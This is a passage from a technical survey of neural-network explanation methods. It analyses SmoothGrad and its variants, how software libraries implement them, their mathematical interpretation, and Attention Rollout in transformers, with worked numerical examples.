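*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) replaces these fixed values with rules. It tries a series of noise levels and picks the one at which the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, stops rising. It then adds copies until the estimate changes by less than 0.005, which took 256 copies per image on average. The noise rule at least ties the choice to the network's behaviour, whereas the 10% to 20% range came from looking at maps of one network.

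### What the visual evaluation can establish

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for the maps, so they judged them by eye on a random sample of 200 images, using Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They looked for visual coherence, meaning highlights on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most.

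"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also tests whether the maps can distinguish two objects in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog. For each image, it rescales the maps for the two classes to between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods did in the paper's examples.

These comparisons are good evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, at least for this network. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, and they don't favour the conjecture over its rival. If scattered pixels drove the decision on a particular image, and different pixels did so on each noisy copy, averaging would remove them too and the map would look just as clean. Smilkov and colleagues also mention another possible cause of the sharpening, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. The stronger effect on uniform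 backgrounds would fit that explanation.

Adding noise during training, an older technique for making networks generalise better, also gave cleaner maps. Smilkov and colleagues tested noise in training only, in averaging only, in both and in neither, on MNIST and Inception. Using noise at both stages gave the most coherent maps. But training with noise produces a different network, so it can't clean up the map of a model already in use.

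### Squares, absolute values and variance

SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the gradients until after it has averaged them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes two methods that change this order. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) calls the squared version SquareGrad.

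With only two noisy copies, the results for a pixel whose derivative changes sign and for one whose derivative stays the same are:

| How the gradients are combined | +3 and −3 | +3 and +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 0 | 3 |
| Mean of absolute values | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 9 | 9 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 9 | 0 |

SmoothGrad highlights only the second pixel, and VarGrad highlights only the first. The other two versions give both pixels the same score. For a linear model, a VarGrad map would be zero everywhere because every derivative is constant.

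A short derivation connects three of these quantities. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be a pixel's noisy derivatives and $\bar{g}$ their mean, which is the SmoothGrad value. The variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (g_k - \bar{g})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2 - 2\bar{g}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k + \bar{g}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2 - \bar{g}^2,$$

because the sum in the middle term, divided by $n$, is $\bar{g}$ again. Rearranging gives

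$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = \text{VarGrad} + (\text{SmoothGrad})^2.$$

The identity is exact when the variance divides by $n$, as here, and not by $n - 1$.

A SmoothGrad-Squared value is the square of the SmoothGrad value plus the variance of the derivatives across the noisy copies. If a derivative takes the values 5 and −3, the mean is 1, the mean square is 17 and the variance is 16, so the variance makes up 94% of the SmoothGrad-Squared value. Where the derivatives vary widely around a small mean, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give nearly the same map, and both mostly measure that variation.

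The original argument for SmoothGrad assumes that the swings in the gradient are meaningless, so it makes sense to average signed gradients and let positive and negative values cancel. Squared gradients can't cancel, so SmoothGrad-Squared keeps the variation that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. Yet when Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, the squared and variance versions beat a random ranking, while plain SmoothGrad did not.

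### Which version the software runs

The formula in the 2017 paper averages signed gradients, but Hooker and colleagues report that the open-source code for SmoothGrad squares them by default, which produces SmoothGrad-Squared. A picture labeled SmoothGrad may therefore show either version.

Current libraries still differ in how they combine the gradients. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from a Google research group, squares them by default through its "magnitude" option. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, also squares them by default, but then takes the square root of their sum and divides by $n$. For the gradients +3 and −3 this gives $\sqrt{18}/2 = 2.12$. The pixels rank in the same order as in SmoothGrad-Squared, but the square root makes the weaker ones look brighter. Captum, a PyTorch library, offers all three versions and uses the plain mean by default. DEEL-AI's library Xplique provides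 SmoothGrad and SquareGrad as separate methods.

| Library | Default noise | Copies | Default combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 15% of the image's range | 25 | Mean of squares |
| MONAI | 15% of the image's range | 25 | Root of the summed squares, divided by $n$ |
| Captum | 1.0 in input units | 5 | Mean |
| DEEL-AI (Xplique) | 0.2 in input units | 50 | Mean |

Captum's SmoothGrad function averages the output of another method, and Captum's plain saliency method returns absolute values unless the user turns this off. Combining the two with default settings gives the mean of absolute values, so the pixel with gradients of +3 and −3 gets 3 instead of 0. The effect on VarGrad is worse, because both absolute values are 3 and their variance is 0 instead of 9. SmoothGrad-Squared is unaffected because squaring removes the sign.

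The right noise level also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Image networks often take pixels that have been shifted and divided by their colour channel's standard deviation, which is about 0.23 for ImageNet images coded from 0 to 1. After this step, Captum's default noise of 1.0 equals about 23% of the original range, slightly above the recommended level. On images still coded from 0 to 1, the same default is 100% of the range and would obscure the image. Xplique's *SquareGrad* documentation recommends scaling the noise to the input, with 0.2 for values between 0 and 1 and 0.4 for values between −1 and 1. PAIR and MONAI avoid the problem by scaling the noise to each image's own range, although low-contrast images then get less noise than high-contrast ones.

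A paper that names SmoothGrad without giving its settings leaves out details that can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Readers need to know the noise level and its units, the number of noisy copies of the input, and whether the gradients' signs were dropped before or after averaging.

### Applying SmoothGrad to transformers

For a vision transformer, SmoothGrad adds noise to the pixels, as it does for a convolutional network. Bacha and George found that smoothed maps from a vision transformer still had a visible patch structure, unlike those from two convolutional networks. Their maps show which parts of a training image influenced a later prediction, but they used the same averaging. Averaging more copies would probably not remove the patch structure, because the noise changes the pixel values but does not move the patch boundaries.

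Words are discrete, so SmoothGrad for text usually adds the noise to each token's embedding. *GrAInS* (2025), which introduces a method for steering language and vision-language models, defines SmoothGrad this way but found Integrated Gradients more reliable for its purpose.

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that implements SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad for text transformers. Its SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, averages the gradients over the noisy copies, and then reduces each token's averaged gradient to one score. Opposite gradients can cancel in this average. Taking the norm of each noisy gradient before averaging would prevent that, just as taking absolute values does for pixels. By default, the library also multiplies the gradients by the embeddings, so its standard output is a smoothed version of gradient times input.

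The 10% to 20% rule is hard to apply to embeddings because their scale varies between models. Interpreto's SmoothGrad uses 10 copies and a noise level of 0.1 by default, but the example in its documentation uses 50 copies and a level of 0.01. In an embedding with 768 entries, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ forms a vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt{768}$, which is 2.8 for the default and 0.28 for the example. If the embedding has a length of 1.4, the default noise is twice as long and would obscure the word, while the example's noise is a fifth as long and would leave the word largely intact. Users therefore need to compare the noise with their own model's embeddings before they trust the map.

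## What the averaged gradient measures

When SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, its expected map is the exact gradient of a different function: the model blurred by Gaussian noise. If $f$ is the class score, the blurred score of an input is the average score of its noisy copies,

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Differentiating this and moving the derivative inside the average gives

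$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big],$$

and SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from $n$ copies. The blur acts on the score and leaves the picture sharp. The blurred model gives a photograph the mean score of many grainy versions of it.

Smilkov and colleagues presented the averaging as a way to smooth the gradient. The identity shows that the averages at different inputs are also the gradient of a single function, the blurred model. A SmoothGrad map is therefore a plain saliency map of that model and measures its sensitivity.

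Saturation can persist for the same reason. In the earlier example of $S = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, SmoothGrad gives each input a score equal to the probability that noise pushes $x_1 + x_2$ below 1. This probability is 0.0002 for $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.5$, so the map stays almost blank until the noise is strong enough to move samples out of the flat region.

### When the identity holds

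Moving the derivative inside the average is valid if the score is continuous, is smooth except at kinks like those of a ReLU, and has gradients with a finite average size over the noise. ReLU networks meet these conditions. They have no gradient exactly at a kink, but adding random noise almost never puts the input on one.

The identity fails if the score has a jump. Suppose the score is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average of the noisy derivatives is zero. But the blurred score rises from 0 to 1, with a slope of $0.40/\sigma$ at the jump. SmoothGrad would return a blank map for a model that first rounds its inputs to a few levels, even if the blurred score depended heavily on those inputs.

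Taking absolute values before averaging also breaks the identity between the averaged gradient and the gradient of the blurred score. For the score $|x|$ at $x = 0$, half of the noisy derivatives are 1 and half are −1. Their average is 0, which is the slope of the blurred score, but their average absolute value is 1. With several inputs, the averaged absolute values may not be the gradient of any function. For $f = x_1 x_2$, they are $\mathbb{E}|x_2+\varepsilon_2|$ and $\mathbb{E}|x_1+\varepsilon_1|$. If these were the partial derivatives of one function, the first would have to change with $x_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $x_1$, and at $(1, 0)$ it doesn't. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains predictions of networks that work on graphs, defines SmoothGrad as the average length of the noisy gradients, so the identity doesn't apply to its version. Taking absolute values after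 averaging, for display, doesn't cause this problem.

The noisy copies also provide a way to check, with little extra computation, whether the blurred model resembles the original. The forward passes already produce the class scores, and their averages are the blurred model's scores. If the highest-scoring class changes, the map explains a model that classifies the input differently from the one in use.

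### A worked example

The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its derivative, $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, ranges from −4 to 6 and equals 6 at $x = 0$. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the line unchanged and multiplies the ripple by $e^{-1250\sigma^2}$, so the smoothed gradient at $x = 0$ is $1 + 5e^{-1250\sigma^2}$.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Height of the ripple after blurring | Gradient at $x = 0$ |
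|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0.1 | 6.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.061 | 4.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.0044 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | less than 0.000001 | 1.00 |

These gradients are all correct, but each describes a change in $x$ of a different size, set by the noise level. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.001 raises the score by 0.006, as the plain gradient predicts. Raising it from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.97, which is close to what the gradient at $\sigma = 0.1$ predicts.

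These are averages over infinitely many copies, whereas a real map also has sampling error. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the noisy derivatives cover the ripple's whole cycle almost evenly and have a standard deviation of 3.5. The average of 50 copies therefore has a standard error of about $3.5/\sqrt{50} = 0.5$, so a typical run gives a value between 0.5 and 1.5 when the exact answer is 1.00. With 5,000 copies the standard error is 0.05. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, obtain the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for averaged relevance maps in general. They note that for gradients the constant multiplying this rate depends on the size of the network's weights, so two networks can need quite different numbers of copies.

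Averaging more copies does not remove the effect of $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the average settles at 4.03, not at 6 or 1. Rerunning SmoothGrad with a different random seed shows whether leftover speckle in the map comes from sampling error, which changes between runs, or from the blurred model, which stays the same.

### SmoothGrad as a linear fit

Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution, expresses the smoothed gradient without any gradients of the model. The blurred score is an integral of $f(a)$ times the Gaussian density centred on $x$, and one can differentiate the density instead of $f$. The result is

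$$\frac{\partial f_\sigma}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a = x + \varepsilon.$$

A pixel gets a large positive value if the score tends to be higher in copies where noise made that pixel brighter. This form gives the blurred model's gradient even when the score has jumps. For the step function above, it gives the correct slope of $0.40/\sigma$.

A covariance divided by a variance is also the slope of a regression line. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used this to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that feeds a model altered versions of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Their variant, C-LIME, draws the altered versions from a Gaussian around the input and fits an ordinary linear model by least squares. It omits LIME's distance weights,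 complexity penalty and sorting of feature values into bins. They prove that C-LIME's weights and the SmoothGrad map are equal in expectation when both use the same noise. In the ripple example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the line that best fits the noisy outputs has a slope of 1.00.

Experiments tested the result on small networks with 2 to 15 input features, trained on three datasets: simulated points, Polish company accounts and online shopping sessions. The difference between the two explanations shrank as the number of copies grew, and they agreed closely with about 100 copies.

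SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, but C-LIME needs far more computation for images. A linear fit has no unique solution with fewer samples than unknown weights, so C-LIME on the raw pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image would need more than 150,000 runs of the network. SmoothGrad needs only one backward pass per noisy copy. Under the paper's bounds, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME.

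Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the expected map is robust, meaning that a small change to the input can't change it much. They claim that if no gradient of the model is longer than $G$, moving the input by a distance $\delta$ changes the map by at most $G\delta/(2\sigma)$. This constant is too small. For the score $|x|$, which has $G = 1$, the smoothed gradient at zero changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds the stated limit of $0.50/\sigma$. They lose a factor of 2 when converting a difference between two averages into a distance between two probability distributions. With the factor restored, the bound is $G\delta/\sigma$, so the map is still robust.

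In the ripple example, smoothing makes the gradient less sensitive to small changes in the input. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.063$, the plain gradient falls from 6 to −4, while the smoothed gradient at $\sigma = 0.05$ falls only from 1.22 to 0.78. But the bound on this sensitivity follows from the blur alone and would hold for any model with gradients of the same maximum length, so it provides no evidence that the map is faithful to the original model.

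### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argue that it doesn't. They expand the noisy gradients in a Taylor series around the original input and average the result. With a single input, the expansion is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x+\varepsilon)\big] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

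The terms with odd powers of the noise vanish because positive and negative noise are equally likely. This leaves the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues find no term in this sum that corresponds to smoothing, and conclude that SmoothGrad adds information about higher derivatives. They conjecture that higher derivatives may be connected with good explanations.

The expansion is correct for smooth functions, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because the higher derivatives are how a Taylor series represents smoothing. Where the gradient has a peak, its own second derivative, $f'''$, is negative, so the first correction lowers the peak. In a trough $f'''$ is positive and the correction raises it. For the ripple at $\sigma = 0.02$, the series begins

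$$6 - 2.5 + 0.625 - 0.104 + 0.013 - \dots = 4.03,$$

which is the value in the table. The same holds with many inputs, where the series in the paper matches the expansion of a Gaussian blur term by term. The two descriptions are the same whenever the series converges.

Only the blur description works for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its second and higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and under the series noise would leave the gradient unchanged. For example, the higher derivatives of $\max(0, x)$ are all zero at $x = 0.01$, so the series gives a gradient of 1 for any noise level. But with $\sigma = 0.1$, 46% of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the derivative is 0, so the smoothed gradient is 0.54.

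Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, but reply that neural networks and smooth functions can approximate each other closely. However, two functions with similar values can have very different derivatives. The ripple moves $f(x)$ at most 0.1 from the straight line, yet at zero it changes the first derivative by 5 and the third by 12,500. A series built from the derivatives of a smooth approximation may therefore describe the network itself poorly.

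The same paper concludes that VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients, is independent of the gradient. This is true in the narrow sense that adding a linear term to the score shifts all the noisy gradients equally and leaves their variance unchanged.

### The noise level selects a frequency band

The ripple faded as $\sigma$ grew, but the line did not. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* generalizes this by treating the model's output as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the patterns in the picture are, although the paper reports that models often respond to fine patterns in a high-frequency way.

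Suppose the output contains a wave of height $A$ and frequency $k$, such as $A\sin(kx)$. Differentiating multiplies its height by $k$, so the plain gradient exaggerates fast waves, and even tiny ones can dominate the map. Averaging over noise multiplies the height by $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$, which removes fast waves first. Together they give

$$A\,k\,e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2}.$$

Among waves of equal height, those with frequency $k = 1/\sigma$ contribute most to the averaged gradient, and the contribution falls off at lower and higher frequencies. The averaged gradient therefore acts as a band-pass filter. It responds most to frequencies around 50 when the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.02, and around 10 when it is 0.1.

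Two settings can therefore rank the same features in opposite orders. Let $S = 2x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$ and compute the map at $(0, 0)$:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad, $x_1$ | SmoothGrad, $x_2$ | SmoothGrad-Squared, $x_1$ | SmoothGrad-Squared, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.00 | 4 | 25.0 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3.03 | 4 | 14.2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.22 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.00 | 4 | 12.5 |

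With SmoothGrad, $x_2$ is the more important feature at a noise level of 0.02 but nearly irrelevant at 0.05. A user who tries several noise levels and keeps the map that looks most sensible is changing what the map measures, and may mistake that change for an improvement in quality.

The paper's formal proof that maps can contradict each other concerns SmoothGrad-Squared, and it relies on a formula in which noise suppresses high frequencies, as it does in SmoothGrad. The table shows that this formula can't hold in general. Squared gradients don't cancel, so the value for $x_2$ levels off at 12.5 instead of falling almost to zero as the formula implies, and the ranking never reverses. The paper's SmoothGrad-Squared maps for ResNet-50 do change markedly with the settings, so that version is also unstable, but the band-pass account explains the instability only for signed gradients.

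Signed averaging can also miss pixels that affect the score. If a pixel already has the ideal brightness for a class, making it brighter or darker may lower the score equally. The noisy derivatives then cancel, and the pixel gets zero at every noise level. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer squared gradients. It also proposes SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over a range of noise levels. Users don't have to pick a single level, but they do have to choose which levels to include and how to weight them.

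Much of the speckle in plain gradient maps seems to accurately record abrupt changes in the network's output. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU and varied how sharp its corner was. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet at two image sizes, with ten random seeds for each. The sharper the corner, the more fine-grained the plain gradient maps were on average. Even accurate speckle can matter little to the decision, just as the ripple matters little when $x$ changes by much more than 0.1.

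They argue that SmoothGrad explains a smooth surrogate for the model, which makes the map simpler but less faithful. They call the difference between the surrogate's map and the model's own map the explanation gap, and measure it by comparing how much fine detail each contains. A large gap is a useful warning sign, but a small one is less informative because two maps can contain the same amount of detail in different places. They propose training a smoother network instead, so that the plain gradient is already readable and describes the model in use.

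### Noisy copies outside the data

The blurred score averages over images of a kind the network may never have been trained on. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured one part of this problem on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 copies of each and noise at 20% of the value range. On average, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected. More copies don't help, because they only estimate the same average more precisely.

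AdaptGrad sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the valid range. At the recommended setting, with pixels coded from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.22, a pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure white pixel gets none. Almost all the noisy values stay within the range. The identity still applies to each map, but the blur depends on the image, so maps of two photographs describe differently blurred models.

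Zhou and colleagues attribute the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps after averaging many copies to the invalid pixel values. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because AdaptGrad also changes the amount of noise that most pixels receive. Even if every pixel value is valid, a photograph covered in heavy grain can look unlike anything in the training set, and the network's gradients there may reveal little about how it handles clean photographs. Sarpong and Commey say authors should report the distribution of perturbations as one of their assumptions, because it determines which inputs count as nearby.

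### Noise that moves the map

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue that noise can also move the bright regions of a map, whereas the discussion so far considers only changes in each pixel's brightness. If five noisy maps each have one bright pixel of value 1, each in a different one of five neighbouring positions, their pixelwise average has five pixels of value 0.2. The average suggests a wide area of weak relevance, which none of the five maps contains.

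Two mechanisms have been proposed for how noise changes the gradient. Max pooling, which many convolutional networks use to shrink their internal grids, keeps only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back to that position alone. A little noise can make a neighbouring value the largest, and the gradient then goes there instead. In a transformer, the attention weights appear as factors in the backward pass, so noise that changes which tokens attend to each other changes where the gradient goes.

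The evidence comes from one model that forecasts the weather over France an hour ahead, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. The maps relate its rain forecasts for Paris to high-altitude wind. Across 100 rainy events, moderate noise moved the maps' centre of mass by 10 to 15 km on average and changed the forecast error by less than 1%. When the model ran five steps ahead, using each forecast as the next input, the brightest point moved by up to about 115 km.

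These figures show that the maps are unstable, but they are weaker evidence that bright regions move, because new speckle far from Paris would also shift the centre of mass. The analysis of where relevance left and arrived does show it moving to adjacent positions, but it uses optimal transport, which computes the shortest moves that turn one map into the other and so tends to find short ones. The tested model shrinks its grid with strided convolutions, so max pooling probably played no part in these results.

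WassersteinGrad replaces the pixelwise average with a Wasserstein barycentre. If each noisy map is a pile of sand, the barycentre is the arrangement that takes the least total effort to reshape into all of them, where effort grows with the square of the distance moved. In the example with five neighbouring bright pixels, the exact barycentre is one bright pixel in the middle. The basic version takes absolute values first, so it loses the sign of the gradient.

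Whether the pixelwise average is wrong depends on what the map is supposed to describe. By the identity, a signed average that spreads over a wide area is correct for the blurred model, which responds weakly to all of those positions. The barycentre describes the typical shape of the maps near the input, which may be closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but it is not the gradient of the blurred model.

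WassersteinGrad's barycentre maps were far more stable than SmoothGrad's maps, with one measure of how much a map changes under noise about 21 times lower for one-step forecasts. The advantage was much smaller on a faithfulness test, which alters the highest-ranked grid points and checks whether the forecast gets worse. For five-step forecasts, Essafouri and colleagues report scores of 0.762 for WassersteinGrad and 0.757 for SmoothGrad, with standard errors of about 0.016, so the difference is too small to show that either method is more faithful.

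## Computing Attention Rollout

Attention Rollout uses the attention matrices that a transformer computes during prediction, so unlike the gradient methods, it needs no backward pass. Abnar and Zuidema designed it because the transformer mixes information across tokens, which makes raw attention in the higher layers a poor guide to which input words matter. In the example sentences from their verb-number model, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer and did not show which word mattered.

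Rollout traces the weights back through the lower layers to the input tokens:

1. Run the input through the model and save the attention matrix of every head in every layer.
2. Average the heads in each layer $l$ to get one matrix, $W_l$.
3. Mix it half and half with the identity matrix: $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$.
4. Multiply the matrices from the last layer down to the first: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.
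5. Take the CLS row of $R$ and drop the CLS token's own entry. For an image, arrange the remaining scores in the patch grid.

For an image of 196 patches, the scores form a 14 by 14 grid, which people usually enlarge to the size of the image. The first step, collecting the attention weights, is easy if the software returns them. For example, Keras' *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* gets them for every head and block from a single prediction call.

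The third step accounts for the residual connection. If an attention layer turns the token vectors $V$ into $V + WV$, its output is $(W + I)V$. Each row of $W + I$ sums to two, so the step halves the matrix to make each row sum to one. This treats the layer as if it mixed the token vectors directly, without value matrices, normalisation or MLPs.

Some transformers have no CLS token and instead average the final vectors of all tokens. For tabular models of this kind, *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) scores each token by its column sum in $R$, which gives the same ranking as averaging the rows. Swin, an image transformer, also averages its final tokens but computes attention only within small windows. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) does not apply rollout to Swin, partly because window matrices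 do not define a route between every pair of tokens in the image.

### A two-layer example

Consider a model with two layers and the tokens CLS, $a$ and $b$. The first layer's attention rows are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for CLS, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for $a$ and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for $b$. Mixing with the identity gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

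In the second layer, the CLS row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the raw weight on $b$ is three times the weight on $a$. After mixing, the row is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying it by $A_1$ gives the rollout row:

$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0.05, 0.9, 0.05) + 0.3\,(0.05, 0.05, 0.9) = (0.38,\ 0.285,\ 0.335).$$

The lead of $b$ over $a$ nearly disappears. We can see why by writing the matrix product as a sum over paths. Each path starts at CLS in the top layer, passes through one position in the layer below and ends at an input token. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps.

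| Position in between | Path to $a$ | Path to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| $a$ | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| $b$ | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Sum | 0.285 | 0.335 |

Most of $a$'s score comes through CLS itself, which attended strongly to $a$ in the first layer and carried that content upwards. The last layer's attention row does not show this first-layer attention.

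*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets such products as probabilities. With the residual connection included, the product describes a random walk that starts at CLS in the top layer. At each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. A 12-layer model with 197 tokens has about $10^{25}$ paths from CLS to each patch, but matrix multiplication sums their probabilities without listing them.

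### Combining the heads

Averaging weights all heads equally. *GMAR* (2025) argues that this dilutes the important heads with less relevant ones, and weights the heads by their gradients instead. In multimodal language models, which take images and text, *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the visual tokens. *There is More to Attention* (2025) keeps the heads separate and filters out weak attention in each.

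A simpler option is to take the maximum or minimum over the heads. An implementation that Gildenblat published in 2020 lets the user choose between mean, maximum and minimum. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose one head has the row (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8):

| Rule | Combined row | After rescaling to sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.5, 0.075, 0.425) | (0.5, 0.075, 0.425) |
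| Maximum | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.056, 0.444) |
| Minimum | (0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |

The maximum across heads keeps a token that any one head attends to, while the minimum keeps only tokens that every head attends to. Here the minimum removes the third token's large lead over the second, because only one head attended to the third token.

Gildenblat's code can also discard the smallest attention weights. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used it with a discard ratio of 0.8, which removes the lowest 80% of weights, and described the resulting maps as crisper. But the discarded weights can add up to a large share of the total, so the map can look more focused than the model's attention was. For example, if the lowest 157 of 196 patches have a weight of 0.003 each, they make up 47% of the row.

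Rollout can also be computed for a single head. Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's attention matrix in the layer of interest by the rollout of the layers below, which averages over their heads. Following one head through all the layers would be wrong, because each layer combines the outputs of its heads before passing them on.

### The weight of the residual connection

The equal split assumes that the attention and identity paths contribute equally in every layer. A more general form is $A_l = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l W_l$, where $\lambda_l$ is the share given to attention. In the two-layer example, $b$ leads $a$ by 59% when $\lambda = 1$, by 18% when $\lambda = 0.5$ and by 6% when $\lambda = 0.2$.

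Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measure the share in each layer from the sizes of the vectors. If $X$ is the input to the attention sublayer, $U$ is the update that attention adds and $Y = X + U$ is the result, they set

$$\lambda = \frac{\|Y\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\,\|Y\|}.$$

If $X$ has length 10 and $U$ has length 2 at a right angle to it, $Y$ has length 10.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.11. The difference from the equal split compounds with depth. Over 12 layers, the path that uses only residual connections keeps a weight of $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, under the equal split, but about 25% with $\lambda = 0.11$ in every layer. If the true share is near 0.11, standard rollout greatly overstates how much the tokens mix.

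### Causal decoders

The residual share matters most in causal decoders, which generate text from left to right. Their tokens cannot attend to later ones, so at each layer down, a path either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one. A path that reaches the first token stays there, because that token can attend only to itself.

Suppose a decoder has three tokens and 12 layers, and each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. The rollout row for the last token, which predicts the next word, is then:

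| Share given to attention | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.437 |

Standard rollout gives 94% of the relevance to the first token, even though no attention row gives that token more weight than any other visible token. Wu and colleagues prove that in attention without residual connections, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text contains, provided the weight matrices stay bounded. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that with residual connections, giving attention any fixed positive share eventually leads to the same collapse.

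They also compared rollout with measured influence in ten pretrained language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each position in a 256-token text, they measured the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability and averaged it over many texts. The typical profile was U-shaped, with the most influence at the start and the end. They then measured the distance between each rollout profile and this one, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means all the weight sits at opposite ends of the text. Across three text collections, the mean distance was 0.62 for rollout without the residual connection, 0.60 with the equal split and 0.09 with the measured share. Measuring influence by blanking out tokens instead of taking gradients gave nearly the same result.

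This is strong evidence against the equal split in such models, since all three versions used the same matrices and differed only in the residual share. However, the matrices contained only the effect of position for half of the models and included the value and output projections for the other half, so neither set was plain averaged attention. The equal split also did better in some models on texts of 2,048 tokens. For one version of BLOOM, its distance was 0.15, against 0.14 for the measured share, though for a large Qwen model the figures were 0.74 and 0.06. Because the profiles are averages over many texts, they do not show whether the adjusted rollout finds the right word in a particular sentence.

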